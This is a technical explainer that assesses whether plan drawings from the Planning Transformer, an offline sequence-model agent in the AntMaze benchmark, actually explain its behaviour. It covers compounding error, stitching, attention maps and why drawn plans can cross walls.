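# Drawing the plans of sequence-model agents in mazes: what the drawings explain and where they fail

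## How a sequence model plans a route through a maze

A plan drawing shows, on a map of the maze, the route that an artificial agent predicts it will take. Some agents produce this route before they act, as a short list of future positions that a researcher can plot. Clinton and Lieck (2024), in *Planning Transformer*, drew such plans for a simulated four-legged robot. They presented the drawings as showing where the robot was about to go and, when it got stuck at a wall, why. How much a drawing can explain depends on how the agent makes the plan and what the agent then does with it.

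### Learning to act from recordings

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and the agent usually improves it by trial and error.

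In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and takes no action of its own until training is over. This suits fields where a bad experiment is expensive or dangerous, and the survey *Transformer-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives healthcare, driving and robot manipulation as examples. But the agent cannot find out what happens in situations missing from the recordings. Researchers call these situations out-of-distribution, and an agent that enters one may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run.

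The Decision Transformer, which dates from 2021, turns offline reinforcement learning into a problem of predicting sequences. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it, and here the items (or "tokens") are pieces of a recorded run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the order:

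$$\dots,\; \hat{R}_t,\; s_t,\; a_t,\; \hat{R}_{t+1},\; s_{t+1},\; a_{t+1},\; \dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. The remaining item, $\hat{R}_t$, is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards still to come in a run of $T$ steps:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_{k+1}$$

The network learns to imitate recorded runs, using a label for how each run turned out. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) describes training the network on fixed-length segments of the recordings to reduce the squared difference between the action it predicts and the recorded action. The label is the return-to-go, which is the total reward the run collected from that point on. When the agent is in use, the future rewards are unknown, so the operator enters the return they want, and the network predicts the action that would belong to a run with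 that return. Sequence-model agents are agents that treat control in this way, as predicting the next items in a sequence of states, actions and goals or rewards.

Long routes are hard for sequence models trained on recordings because small errors build up, a problem called compounding error. If the network steers a robot slightly wide of a corner, the robot ends up in a position that the recordings cover less well. The next action is then likely to be a little worse, and the robot drifts further from the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this to a learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, and derives a loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

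The loss grows roughly with the square of the route's length because a longer route offers more chances to go wrong and leaves more to lose after each error. Suppose one action in a thousand throws the robot off course and it never recovers. It then loses about 70 steps on average on a 400-step route, but less than one on a 40-step route. Making the route ten times shorter therefore cuts the loss almost ninetyfold.

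Errors can grow even faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy's prediction error can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps even when it satisfies a standard bound. These are worst cases, though, and errors compound less when data is plentiful. In the robot-control experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors mattered a good deal with 100 demonstrations but only modestly with 200 to 1,000.

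### AntMaze

The standard benchmark for testing such agents on long routes is AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot with eight joints, the "Ant", must walk through a maze to a goal position. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced AntMaze as part of a larger suite for offline reinforcement learning. It was adapted from a simpler maze task by replacing a rolling ball with the Ant.

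An action in AntMaze is a list of eight numbers. In the version documented by the Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page, these are the torques at the hip and ankle of each leg. No action means "go left", so the agent has to learn both how to walk and where to walk from the same recordings. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) estimate that the longest task in the original benchmark takes at least about 400 time steps.

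The state has 29 numbers. Two are the ant's x and y position, according to *Navigation with QPHIL* (2024), and the other 27 describe its body: the height and orientation of the torso, the joint angles, and the velocities of all these parts. The goal is another pair of coordinates. The reward is 1 when the ant reaches the goal (within half a metre, in the Farama version) and 0 otherwise.

None of these numbers describes the maze. The agent has no map, no camera and no sensor for nearby walls, and a wall affects its state only once the ant has walked into it. Instead of a map, the agent has a large record of where other ants went. To create this record, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to walk to given targets, then fed it waypoints from a planner that laid out paths through the maze. Each dataset holds a million time steps of these walks. No recorded path runs through a wall, so in principle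 a network can learn the layout from where the paths do and don't go.

That evidence is indirect, because a patch of floor that no ant crossed leaves the same gap in the data as a wall. *DMC-VB* (2024) describes a related ant maze whose layout is also missing from the state. There, however, the training policy earns a reward at every step based on its shortest-path distance from the target, which accounts for the walls. The AntMaze reward gives no such information until the ant reaches the goal.

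The original mazes are U-shaped, medium and large, and other researchers later added an "ultra" maze. In the "diverse" datasets, the recorded ants walk between random starts and goals. In the "play" datasets, people picked the starts and goals. Clinton and Lieck report that test runs on the diverse mazes always start at the bottom left, with the goal at the top right. They add that agents do better with this arrangement than they would with random goals, because the ant has a bias towards the top right corner.

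AntMaze was built to test what Fu and colleagues call stitching. If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, a good agent should be able to go from A to C, though no recorded ant did. The plain Decision Transformer is bad at this. *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Decision Transformer's published scores, which here are the percentage of runs that reach the goal. They are above 60 in the U-shaped maze, below 1 in the medium mazes and 0 in the large ones.

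Clinton and Lieck's first explanation is compounding error, while Lei and colleagues point to the return-to-go. When the only reward comes at the end, every step of a successful run is labeled 1 and every step of a failed run is labeled 0. A junction that lies on both a successful run and a failed one gets both labels, and neither indicates whether the junction is a good place to be. By their measure, the return-to-go distinguished better from worse for only 25% of recorded state-action pairs in the medium maze, compared with 92% for an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal from each state.

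Both accounts are probably partly right. One result in Clinton and Lieck's paper supports the second account more strongly than their introduction does. A version of their model that receives the goal's coordinates but makes no plan scores 41 in a medium maze where the plain Decision Transformer scores 0. Much of the plain model's failure therefore came from missing information about the goal's location and had little to do with the length of the route.

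The original mazes now look fairly easy for newer methods. The planner in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores 98.6 in the U-shaped maze and 87.0 in a medium one. Park and colleagues have built longer ant mazes that need about 1,000 steps.

### The Planning Transformer

To handle long routes, Clinton and Lieck give the network intermediate targets. Their Planning Transformer keeps the Decision Transformer's sequence of returns, states and actions, and adds a plan near the beginning. The plan is an ordered list of Planning Tokens, each a prediction of the agent's state at one future time step. Each predicted state serves as a subgoal, an intermediate state for the agent to reach on the way to the final goal. The network then predicts each action as before, but with the plan as part of its input.

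Clinton and Lieck make the training examples for plans by picking a few moments from a recorded run and discarding the rest. They tried spacing the moments at equal intervals of time and at equal intervals of distance walked. They also tried a logarithmic version of each, with many moments early in the run and few late.

If a plan marks five points on a recorded path 32 metres long, equal spacing by distance puts them at 6.4, 12.8, 19.2, 25.6 and 32 metres. Logarithmic spacing might put them at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that the plan is detailed near the ant and sparse far away. Points can also be spaced by time, but if the ant spends 200 steps shuffling in one corner, equal time intervals put several points there, while equal distances skip over it. In the large maze, distance-based plans scored 82.3 with logarithmic spacing and 81.3 with equal spacing, while time-based plans scored 60.6 and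 47.4. Clinton and Lieck suspect that the distance-based plans contain more information.

The ant's current state is then subtracted from each point of the plan, so the network handles the points relative to that state. For example, a position three metres east of the ant becomes (3, 0) wherever the ant is in the maze. Clinton and Lieck think this helps the network reuse what it has learned in one place when it plans in another, and their score in the large maze was about 30 points lower with absolute coordinates. Because the walls don't move with the ant, the network must still take account of the ant's absolute position to keep the plan out of them. It receives that position separately as part of the state.

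With the goal included, the full input looks like this:

$$(\mathrm{proj}_g(s_0),\; g,\; r_0,\; s_0,\; \text{plan},\; a_0,\; r_1,\; s_1,\; \dots)$$

The sequence begins with the part of the initial state that can be compared with a goal, which in AntMaze is the ant's x and y coordinates. Then come the goal $g$, the return-to-go $r_0$ and the state $s_0$. The plan, a list of relative positions from $p_1 - s_0$ to $p_n - s_0$, comes before the first action $a_0$. A transformer of this type predicts each item only from earlier ones, so this order lets it use the plan to predict every action.

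During training, the goal is the last point of the plan, so the network learns to predict which places an ant passed through, given where it started and ended. Because any later position in a run can serve as the goal, even runs that never reached their original target supply usable examples.

One network does both jobs. It has a planning head, an output layer that predicts Planning Tokens, and an action head that predicts joint torques, and the two share all the layers beneath them. The training loss adds up their errors:

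$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \beta \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$$

Both terms are squared errors. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ measures how far the predicted torques are from the recorded ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ measures how far the predicted positions are from those the recorded ant visited. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 in most experiments. Using squared error matters when two good routes lead around the same wall, but explaining why requires some geometry.

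Clinton and Lieck believe that training the two heads together leads the network towards plans that are useful for choosing actions. The loss only partly supports this, because its planning term trains every token to match a recorded position, whether or not knowing that position is helpful, and the two objectives affect each other only through the shared layers.

The plan's source differs between training and use, which matters a good deal for reading the drawings. In training, the plan in the input comes from the recording, so the ant did go to those places, and the recorded actions took it there. In use, the network predicts the plan itself and may get it wrong. The action head was never trained on plans that no ant could follow.

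To make a plan, the network starts with the goal, the return-to-go and the current state, with zeros in the positions reserved for the plan. It fills in the plan tokens in order, running once for each token with the earlier ones in place. An early error can therefore cause errors in later tokens, because the network receives no new observations between runs to correct it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that take their own predictions as input, and lists periodically returning to observed evidence as one remedy.

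Replanning provides that return. After a set number of time steps, called the replanning interval, the agent discards its plan and makes a new one from the ant's current position. Clinton and Lieck found that shorter intervals gave better results but required more computation. Their main text gives a range of 10 to 50 steps.

For AntMaze they settled on:

- ten Planning Tokens in each plan;
- only the x and y position in each token, without the body state or actions;
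- logarithmic spacing;
- a new plan every 10 time steps.

On a route of 400 steps that comes to some forty plans, of which a drawing usually shows one or a few.

The Planning Transformer's plan is a forecast of where a recorded ant with the same start and goal would have gone. The network then uses this forecast as an input when it predicts actions. Unlike an ordinary route planner, it does not compare several routes and keep the best, and Clinton and Lieck say that their method performs no search.

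### From a plan to a drawing

To draw the plan, we undo the subtraction. In this example, the ant is at (12, 4) and its goal is at (20, 13), both in metres, and the plan has four tokens instead of ten.

| Token | Relative to the ant | Position on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (13, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (15, 4) |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (19, 5) |
| 4 | (8, 9) | (20, 13) |

Each position in the right-hand column is a keypoint. To draw the plan, the illustrator marks the keypoints on the map and joins them with straight lines. The position to add back is the one the ant had when it made the plan. Ten steps later the ant may be at (12.6, 4.1), and that would be the position to add back for the new plan.

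The network predicts only the keypoints, and whoever draws the plan adds the lines between them. With logarithmic spacing, the last line can be long. The third and fourth keypoints above are about eight metres apart, and the network has predicted nothing for the stretch between them, where there could well be a wall.

Clinton and Lieck describe the drawing as a projection of the plan into two dimensions. For AntMaze, this projection loses nothing, because each token has only two numbers and the drawing shows both. They also tested a robot arm working in a kitchen. Its plans contain the complete state of the scene as well as actions, so a two-dimensional drawing would have to leave out most of the plan.

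An AntMaze drawing can show every keypoint of a plan, but it omits other inputs to the action head. The action head also receives the ant's posture and velocities, the goal, and the last few states and actions.

### Three questions for a plan drawing

The forecast value of a drawn plan is how much better an observer predicts the agent's behaviour with the plan than without it. A match between the plan and the ant's actual path doesn't establish this value on its own. In the AntMaze tests, the ant always starts in the same corner and heads for the same opposite corner, so a person with a map of the maze could guess much of the route without any plan.

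A plan might predict the agent's route accurately without influencing it. The two heads of the Planning Transformer share their layers and receive the same goal, so the plan and actions could agree because both follow from the same internal signals. Testing whether behaviour depends on the plan requires an intervention, such as changing or removing the plan and watching what the agent does. If someone moves the keypoints to the left-hand corridor and the ant takes that corridor, the plan is faithful, meaning that the actions depend on it in the way the drawing suggests.

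In the drawing of a failed run, the ant stands still at a wall and its plan passes straight through the wall. The plan may not have caused the failure. Clinton and Lieck report that a primary cause of failure in AntMaze was the model freezing when its state went out-of-distribution, and that adding a little random noise to the joint torques was a surprisingly effective fix. An ant frozen in an unfamiliar posture would also stand still at a wall, whatever its plan. To tell the two causes apart, it would help to know how often plans cross walls in successful runs, and whether a stuck ant starts walking again when given a plan that goes around the wall.

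## The original evidence: two plan drawings from AntMaze

Clinton and Lieck support their claim about plan drawings with two pictures from the large AntMaze, one of a run that reached the goal and one of a run that didn't. They discuss both in a single paragraph. Like a case report in medicine, this evidence can establish that something happens and suggest a cause, but it can't establish how often it happens or whether the suggested cause is right.

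### The two drawings

In both pictures, a rainbow-coloured line traces the path the ant walked and a star marks the goal. The plans are solid lines with keypoints, starting at red dots. In the successful run, the agent made the plan at the start, and Clinton and Lieck observe that it closely matches the path the ant then took. In the failed run, the ant did not get around a wall, and its plan goes through that wall. Clinton and Lieck conclude that the model "incorrectly inferred that the optimal path to the goal traverses the wall". They argue that the exact reason for the failure would have been hard to find without the drawing. They also suggest that a second model could read such plans and act as a safeguard.

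The successful run is modest but real evidence. The plan came before the path, so it could have been wrong, and it wasn't.

The drawing of the failed run shows that the plan crossed a wall. Clinton and Lieck also treat the plan as the reason the ant got stuck, but that depends on when the agent made the plan, and they give that time only for the successful run. If the ant was still walking freely, the plan may have led it to the wall. If the ant was already stuck, the plan can't explain how it got there, although it might explain why it stayed.

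The word "optimal" also overstates what the network does. The network forecasts a recorded ant's route without comparing alternatives, so it can't have picked the wrong one. No recorded ant walked through a wall, so the forecast was probably bad, unless the crossing comes only from the straight lines between keypoints. The drawing doesn't show why the forecast was bad.

### Counting plans and paths

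"Matches closely" is a judgement by eye about one run. Clinton and Lieck don't measure how well plans and paths agree, and they don't explain how they chose the two runs. For the large maze, they had about 247 successes and 53 failures to choose from, since their score of 82.3 averages 100 test runs from each of three separately trained networks.

A count over those 300 runs would have been much more informative than the pictures. It could have covered how often the ant took the corridors in its plan, and how many of the 53 failures and 247 successes involved a wall-crossing plan. The count for the successes would have been the most useful. If plans cross walls in 60% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, a crossing is a strong clue that something has gone wrong, but if the figures are 60% and 50%, it is a very weak one.

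Evidence from another planner suggests that the second case is plausible. In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined CompDiffuser, which builds a long route by joining short overlapping segments. They sampled 20 plans for each of five tasks in a giant ant maze. Depending on the task, 15% to 60% of the plans stayed out of the walls, yet ants using the planner reached the goal in 67% of test runs. Unless the plans in those runs were better than the sampled ones, some ants arrived even though their plan crossed a wall. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a milder version, in which the farthest subgoal sometimes lies in a wall while the nearest one stays reachable. Neither result shows how often this happens with the Planning Transformer, where it could be much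 rarer.

Clinton and Lieck also report no run with an altered plan, although ten pairs of numbers would be easy to overwrite.

Some of the counting was possible with the methods available then. A year earlier, in *Waypoint Transformer* (2023), Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues had described a similar agent, which predicts an intermediate target, or waypoint, about 30 steps ahead. They plotted the ant's position over 100 runs in a large maze and drew the generated waypoints for comparison, and the waypoints corresponded to the paths.

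Badrinath and colleagues also plotted 100 runs of a version without waypoints. To reach the goal, an ant had to join two recorded routes. Without waypoints, it got past the place where the routes meet in only 45% of runs, and failing to get past that place accounted for 82% of its failures. With waypoints, it got past in 87% of runs. Badrinath and colleagues could therefore say where most of the failures happened, and how many there were, without interpreting any single run.

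Clinton and Lieck posted their paper in September 2024, marked as submitted to the AI conference AAAI. In early 2026 its public listing still had only that first version and linked to no code. No replication seems to have appeared. Waide and Lieck (2026) describe the Planning Transformer in one sentence of *Decision Titan*, as a model that conditions its actions on its expectation of the future, but they do not run it.

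### The ant that freezes

Clinton and Lieck report the other cause of failure, freezing in out-of-distribution states, in an appendix. They eased it with noise, which they set at 35% in the U-shaped and medium mazes and 20% in the large and ultra mazes, but they don't define these percentages. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) gives the range of each joint torque as −1 to 1, so 20% may mean noise of about 0.2, which is enough to move a leg.

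They don't describe why a freeze continues either, but their remedy fits a simple account. Suppose the ant catches a leg on a corner and ends up in a posture that isn't in the recordings. The network has no similar example to imitate, and its torques happen to hold the joints still. The state barely changes, so at the next step the network receives almost the same input and returns almost the same torques. After ten steps, its short memory holds ten nearly identical states. The plan also repeats, because the agent keeps replanning from the same position towards the same goal. Noise breaks the loop by nudging the joints until the ant is back in a posture that the recordings cover.

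A plan drawing would be a poor way to detect this. Its keypoints show only positions, so the plans for an ant on its back and an ant in mid-stride at the same spot start from the same red dot. The network receives the ant's posture when it predicts a plan, so a strange posture could distort the plan, but a viewer couldn't tell from the drawing that posture was the cause.

Clinton and Lieck discovered the freezing by plotting the paths the ants had walked. A path that stops dead is visible without any plan.

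Noise changes the torques after the network has chosen them and leaves the current plan unchanged, so if a frozen ant shakes loose and then reaches the goal, it presumably didn't need a better plan. But shaking also moves the ant a little, and the next plan, made from the new position, may go around the wall where the old one went through it. The success of the noise therefore doesn't fully rule out a bad plan as the cause. Comparing scores with and without noise would at least show how many failures it prevents, but Clinton and Lieck don't give that comparison.

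It would also help to know whether the noise was on during the failed run in the drawing. If it was, the ant got stuck despite the remedy, so a simple freeze is less likely and the wall explanation somewhat more likely. If the drawing comes from an earlier version of the agent without the noise, freezing is the most likely explanation.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that separates errors in planning from errors in walking. Their agent uses a separate controller to turn a planned route into torques. They gave this controller stretches of recorded paths, about 15 units long, instead of generated plans. The ant finished within one unit of the correct endpoint 93% of the time. It failed the other 7% of the time even though an ant had already walked the route. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, it would fail about 20% of the time on a route made of three such stretches.

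When the controller used camera images, it succeeded only 30% of the time on paths of similar length. A drawing of any failed attempt would still show a good plan. The Planning Transformer has no separate controller, but someone could run a similar test by replacing the plan in its input with recorded positions.

Other agents also fail with plans that look good. In one run in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), the agent describes its chosen plan as successful, but the plan fails when executed. In another example, an agent in a two-dimensional maze issues a stop command before it reaches the goal. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance in offline reinforcement learning often depends on how well the policy generalizes at test time, contrary to the common belief that the main difficulty is estimating how good each state or action is. Freezing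 is a plausible explanation for a stuck ant even without looking at its plan.

### The same corner every time

The drawing of the successful run has a different weakness. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the ant is biased towards that corner anyway. A network with that bias could produce a sensible-looking plan while making little use of the goal's coordinates.

Another maze agent shows how easily a habit can be mistaken for a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five block of squares. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often walked to the top right corner instead. In the training mazes, an agent looking for cheese and an agent heading for the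 corner behave almost identically, so successful runs there would not have exposed the difference, however many there were.

The same test could be run on the Planning Transformer by putting the goal in the bottom right corner and drawing the first plan. If the plan leads there, the network is using the goal. If it still leads to the top right, we can see the habit before the ant takes a step, which would show the value of plan drawings better than either published picture does.

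*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* calls the original AntMaze a limited test because its goal is fixed, and uses newer mazes for its main experiments. Lee and colleagues also use newer mazes and test five start-goal pairs in each.

The first plan is especially uninformative to draw because the start is fixed. The network begins every run with nearly the same position, goal and requested return, so it should predict much the same plan whether the run is about to succeed or fail. The ant then makes most of its turns while following later plans. The first plan may match the final path because all the plans were consistent, or it may match even if several later plans went badly wrong and the ant recovered. For a failed run, the most useful picture would show every plan from the last fifty or so steps before the ant stopped moving.

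### With plans and without

Clinton and Lieck's best evidence that plans matter is that their agent scores 85.4 in the medium maze with plans and 41 with plans "disabled". They report that plans helped in every environment they compared, a lot on long tasks such as the kitchen but only a little on short ones such as controlling a hopping robot.

The paper never defines "disabled", which could mean either training a second network without plans or training one network with plans and switching them off at test time. The comparison is meant to show that the improvement over the Decision Transformer doesn't come from goal-conditioning or better tuning, and the paper calls the version without plans a "goal-conditioned transformer", which suggests a separately trained network. But it also describes comparing "the model" with plans and with plans disabled, which suggests that the same network was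 used for both.

If the comparison used a second network trained without plans, the 44-point gap shows that adding plans to training helps, but not that the finished agent follows its plans. Learning to predict positions far along a route could improve the layers that the planning head and the action head share. The action head could then choose better torques while making little use of the plan. Training without plans removes both this benefit and any benefit from following the plan.

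If the plan was removed only after training, the gap shows that the trained network depends on having a plan in its input. But the network never had to act without one during training, so part of the drop could be due to the unfamiliar input.

How the plan was disabled would also matter. The easiest way is to leave in place the zeros that the network normally overwrites. But plan positions are relative to the ant, so zeros put it at its current position at all ten future moments, and an ant that followed this plan would stand still. If the plan was disabled this way, 41% of runs reached the goal even though following the plan would have kept the ant in place.

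41% of runs succeeded without a usable plan. In those runs, the ant found its way using only the goal's coordinates, its own recent states and whatever the network had learned about the maze. A plan that matches the ant's path may therefore only repeat what the rest of the network would have done without it.

Newer work is clearer about its baselines. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) compares maze agents with and without plans, and states that all versions share the same main network, training data and output stage. The version without plans predicts its moves directly from the main network. Badrinath and colleagues also specified their baseline, comparing two transformers with the same architecture and training settings. In a large maze, the one with waypoints scored 72.5 and the one without scored 33.0.

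They also tested whether the content of the waypoints matters. With waypoints placed by hand, the score was 44.5, better than with none but far below the score with generated ones. As they used less accurate waypoint networks, the score eventually fell to between 35 and 45, about the level without waypoints. So most of the benefit depends on which intermediate target the ant gets, rather than on just having one. Clinton and Lieck's comparison can't show this for the Planning Transformer, because it only contrasts having a plan with having none.

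### Plans without a map

The kitchen tests use FrankaKitchen, a benchmark in which the simulated robot arm must complete four household tasks in any order. In the kitchen-mixed version, it opens a microwave, moves a kettle, turns a burner knob and flips a light switch.

In AntMaze, the x and y position gave the plans clear high-level content. Clinton and Lieck found no such subset of the state for the kitchen, so the plans there contain the full state. Adding the arm's actions to those plans raised the score on kitchen-mixed from 52.3 to 71.3, or from about 2.1 completed tasks to 2.9. In the large ant maze, adding actions to the plans lowered the score from 82.3 to 71.1.

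Clinton and Lieck suggest that including actions makes the kitchen tokens work partly as subtasks. A future state might specify that the kettle is on the back burner, while an action also indicates what the arm is doing at the time. That may well be why the plans work better, but it also makes them harder to draw, because a floor plan can't show the angle of a microwave door, the position of a light switch and the commands to a nine-jointed arm.

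Clinton and Lieck published no plan drawings for the kitchen. One could draw a few numbers, such as the kettle's position over time. That drawing would be readable, but if the arm failed because it approached the kettle with its gripper turned the wrong way, the drawing would not show the mistake. The AntMaze drawings are readable largely because of a choice that happened to suit mazes.

### Attention maps

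Clinton and Lieck offer a second way to look inside the agent, which doesn't need a floor plan. A transformer computes each new item by taking a weighted sum over the items before it:

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the information the network has stored at item $i$, and the attention weight $\alpha_i$ is the share that item receives. The weights add up to 1. An attention map shows the weights as a grid of coloured cells, with a column for each item that receives attention.

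Their map shows one moment halfway through a run in the medium maze, with red, green and blue marking the network's first, second and third layers. They see red at the middle of the plan and green at its end, so they tentatively suggest that the first layer uses the middle of the plan as an immediate target while the second keeps the agent directed towards the final goal.

The column numbers don't quite fit this reading. Clinton and Lieck place the ten Planning Tokens in columns 5 to 15, which is eleven columns. They then give the middle of the plan as columns 4–5 and the end as columns 9–10. This description is correct if those columns are counted from the start of the plan. If they are counted from the edge of the map, as columns 5 to 15 are, column 4 lies before the plan, column 5 is its first token, and columns 9–10 are near its middle. The first layer would then be attending to the ant's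 immediate surroundings, and the second to a point partway along the route.

Even on the favourable count, the middle of the plan falls before the middle of the route, because the tokens are spaced logarithmically. If each token were twice as far from the ant as the one before, the fifth of ten tokens on a 32-metre path would be one metre away.

Reading attention as explanation is also a general problem, one that language-model researchers have argued about for years. Sceptics point out that very different attention weights can often produce the same output, so the weights shown need not be the reason for it. Defenders reply that the network did use these weights to compute its output, and that they aren't meaningless just because others could have produced it too.

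The formula shows why a large weight may matter little. Suppose one item has a weight of 0.9 and a stored value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the sum and the second 0.5, but an attention map would show the first as bright and the second as almost invisible.

By the second layer, each token's representation also includes information from earlier tokens, so the last Planning Token can contain a summary of the whole plan. Green in its column could equally mean that the second layer is using the final position or the whole route.

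Others had inferred strategies from attention patterns before. The project page for *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, by Janner, Li and Levine (2021), captions one pattern as a strategy that depends only on the current state and another as smoothing of actions. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* analyses a much smaller model more thoroughly. It examines the internal circuits of a one-layer Decision Transformer in a grid world and links particular behaviours to combinations of observations and requested returns.

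Waide and Lieck's experiments show what an intervention can add to a picture of a network's internals. They gave a Decision Transformer a long-term memory and tested it on a task where it had to repeat a list of instructions after a long wait. They plotted several internal signals during the wait, including the forgetting gate, which sets how much of the memory the network erases at each update. In one successful run, the gate stayed at about 0.3. At that rate, only $0.7^{21}$, or about 0.06%, of the original memory should have survived until the network needed it, so judging by the plot alone, the run should have failed.

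Another plot suggested that it had succeeded by using momentum, which carries the effect of earlier updates forward into later ones. In every successful run, one part of the network kept a high setting for momentum. Waide and Lieck then trained versions without momentum. At a wait of about 50 steps, the share of training runs that learned the task fell from 100% to 0, and at about 100 steps, from 40% to 0. When they trained the 50-step version for longer, two runs learned the task without momentum, and in both, the forgetting gate had fallen to about 0.05.

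## Why a drawn plan can cross a wall

Clinton and Lieck interpret the wall crossing in their failed run as a mistake about the route. At least four other things can also make a drawn plan cross a wall, and the published drawing isn't enough to tell which caused it in that run. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, each with a check that could confirm it or rule it out.

To find out why a drawn plan crosses a wall, it helps to look first at the keypoints without the lines. If every keypoint is in free space, the crossing comes from a line that either cuts a corner or joins two places with no passage between them. If a keypoint is inside a wall, the network may have averaged two good routes, a decoder may have misplaced the point, or the illustrator may have drawn the plan from the wrong starting position.

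### Straight lines between sparse points

Suppose a corridor runs to the right along the bottom of a map and then turns upwards around a solid block. The block fills the area where x is below 3 and y is above 1, in metres. A plan has consecutive keypoints at (1, 0) and (4, 3), both in the corridor. The straight line between them enters the block at (2, 1) and leaves at (3, 2), so a third of the line is in the wall.

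The straight line between the two keypoints is 4.2 metres long, and an ant following the corridor from one to the other would walk at least 4.5 metres. Both keypoints could easily come from a sensible recorded walk around the corner. With one more keypoint at (3.5, 0.5), the drawn plan would no longer cross the wall, although the route is the same.

Robot planners face the same problem when they check a path for collisions. LaValle (2020) warns that testing individual points doesn't guarantee that the path between them is clear, and suggests using the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle. If the distances at the two ends of a line add up to at least its length, the whole line is clear. In the corridor example, each keypoint is 1 metre from the block, so the distances add up to 2 metres. That is less than half the length of the line, so this test can't guarantee that the line is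 clear.

How strongly a crossing suggests a bad plan depends on the spacing of the keypoints. No point on a line is further from the nearer keypoint than half the line's length, so a line between two keypoints in free space half a metre apart can go at most 25 centimetres into a wall. With Clinton and Lieck's logarithmic spacing, the last gap can be very long. If each keypoint is twice as far along the route as the one before, that gap covers half the route and could span several corners. A crossing near the goal is then weak evidence of a bad plan, while a deep crossing close to the ant is much stronger.

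To check whether the drawn line cuts a corner, someone can find the shortest walkable path between the two keypoints on the map. If that path is only slightly longer than the line, the drawing probably caused the wall crossing.

### A route joined from pieces that don't connect

Suppose two corridors run side by side with a thin wall between them, and the only opening is 15 metres further along. A plan has a keypoint at (6, 1) in the upper corridor and the next at (6, −1) in the lower one. Both keypoints are in free space, and the straight line between them is 2 metres long, but the route through the opening is about 32 metres.

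A network could make this mistake because it receives coordinates but no map. The positions on either side of the wall have similar coordinates, and neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If some recorded ants walked along the upper corridor and others walked from the lower corridor to the goal, the network may join the first group's route to the second group's.

AntMaze gives the network many chances to do this because few recordings cover the whole trip. *Waypoint Transformer* reports that in the large maze, fewer than 5% of the recorded paths through the start or goal region also reach the other region. A plan for the whole route therefore has to combine pieces from different recordings. AntMaze was built to test the joining of overlapping pieces, which is called stitching. If the pieces only come close to each other on opposite sides of a wall, joining them produces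 an impossible route.

A false join fits Clinton and Lieck's interpretation best, since the network would actually be predicting a passage where there is none. It can be identified by comparing the drawn line with the shortest walkable path between its ends, which is 32 metres for a 2-metre line here, but only 4.5 metres for a 4.2-metre line at the cut corner. The recordings provide a second check. If the line cuts a corner, some recorded ants should have passed near both keypoints in the right order and within a reasonable number of steps, whereas none should have done so if it is a false join.

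### Averaging two good routes

Some other maze agents place subgoals inside walls. Averaging can explain this where straight lines can't, even if the network has learned nothing false about the maze.

Let $Y$ be the position of a recorded ant at some future point on its route, given everything the network receives as input. $Y$ varies because different ants took different routes. Let $\mu$ be its mean, and let $p$ be the single position that the network predicts. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

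$$E\|Y-p\|^2 = E\|Y-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu-p\|^2$$

The cross term, $2(\mu-p)\cdot E(Y-\mu)$, vanishes because $Y$ has mean $\mu$. The first term on the right is the spread of the recorded positions, which the network can't change. The second is zero only when $p=\mu$, so the mean is the best prediction. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) derived this result for flexible networks with unlimited data and pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

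In a simple example, a wall at x = 4 runs from y = −1 to y = 1. Half the recorded ants pass above it at (4, 2) and half pass below it at (4, −2). The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is (4, 0), in the middle of the wall, where the error is always 4. A prediction of (4, 2), where ants do pass, has an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours (4, 0), even though no ant can be there.

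If 70% of the ants pass above the wall, the mean moves to (4, 0.8), which is still inside the wall. The mean leaves the wall only when more than 75% of the ants pass on the same side.

All of this depends on squaring the error. Clinton and Lieck call their plan loss an "L2 norm" loss. In machine learning this usually means squared error, but taken literally it means plain distance, and plain distance gives a different answer:

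| Share of ants passing above | Best prediction, squared error | Best prediction, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (4, 0), in the wall | any point between the two positions |
| 70% | (4, 0.8), in the wall | (4, 2) |
| 80% | (4, 1.2) | (4, 2) |

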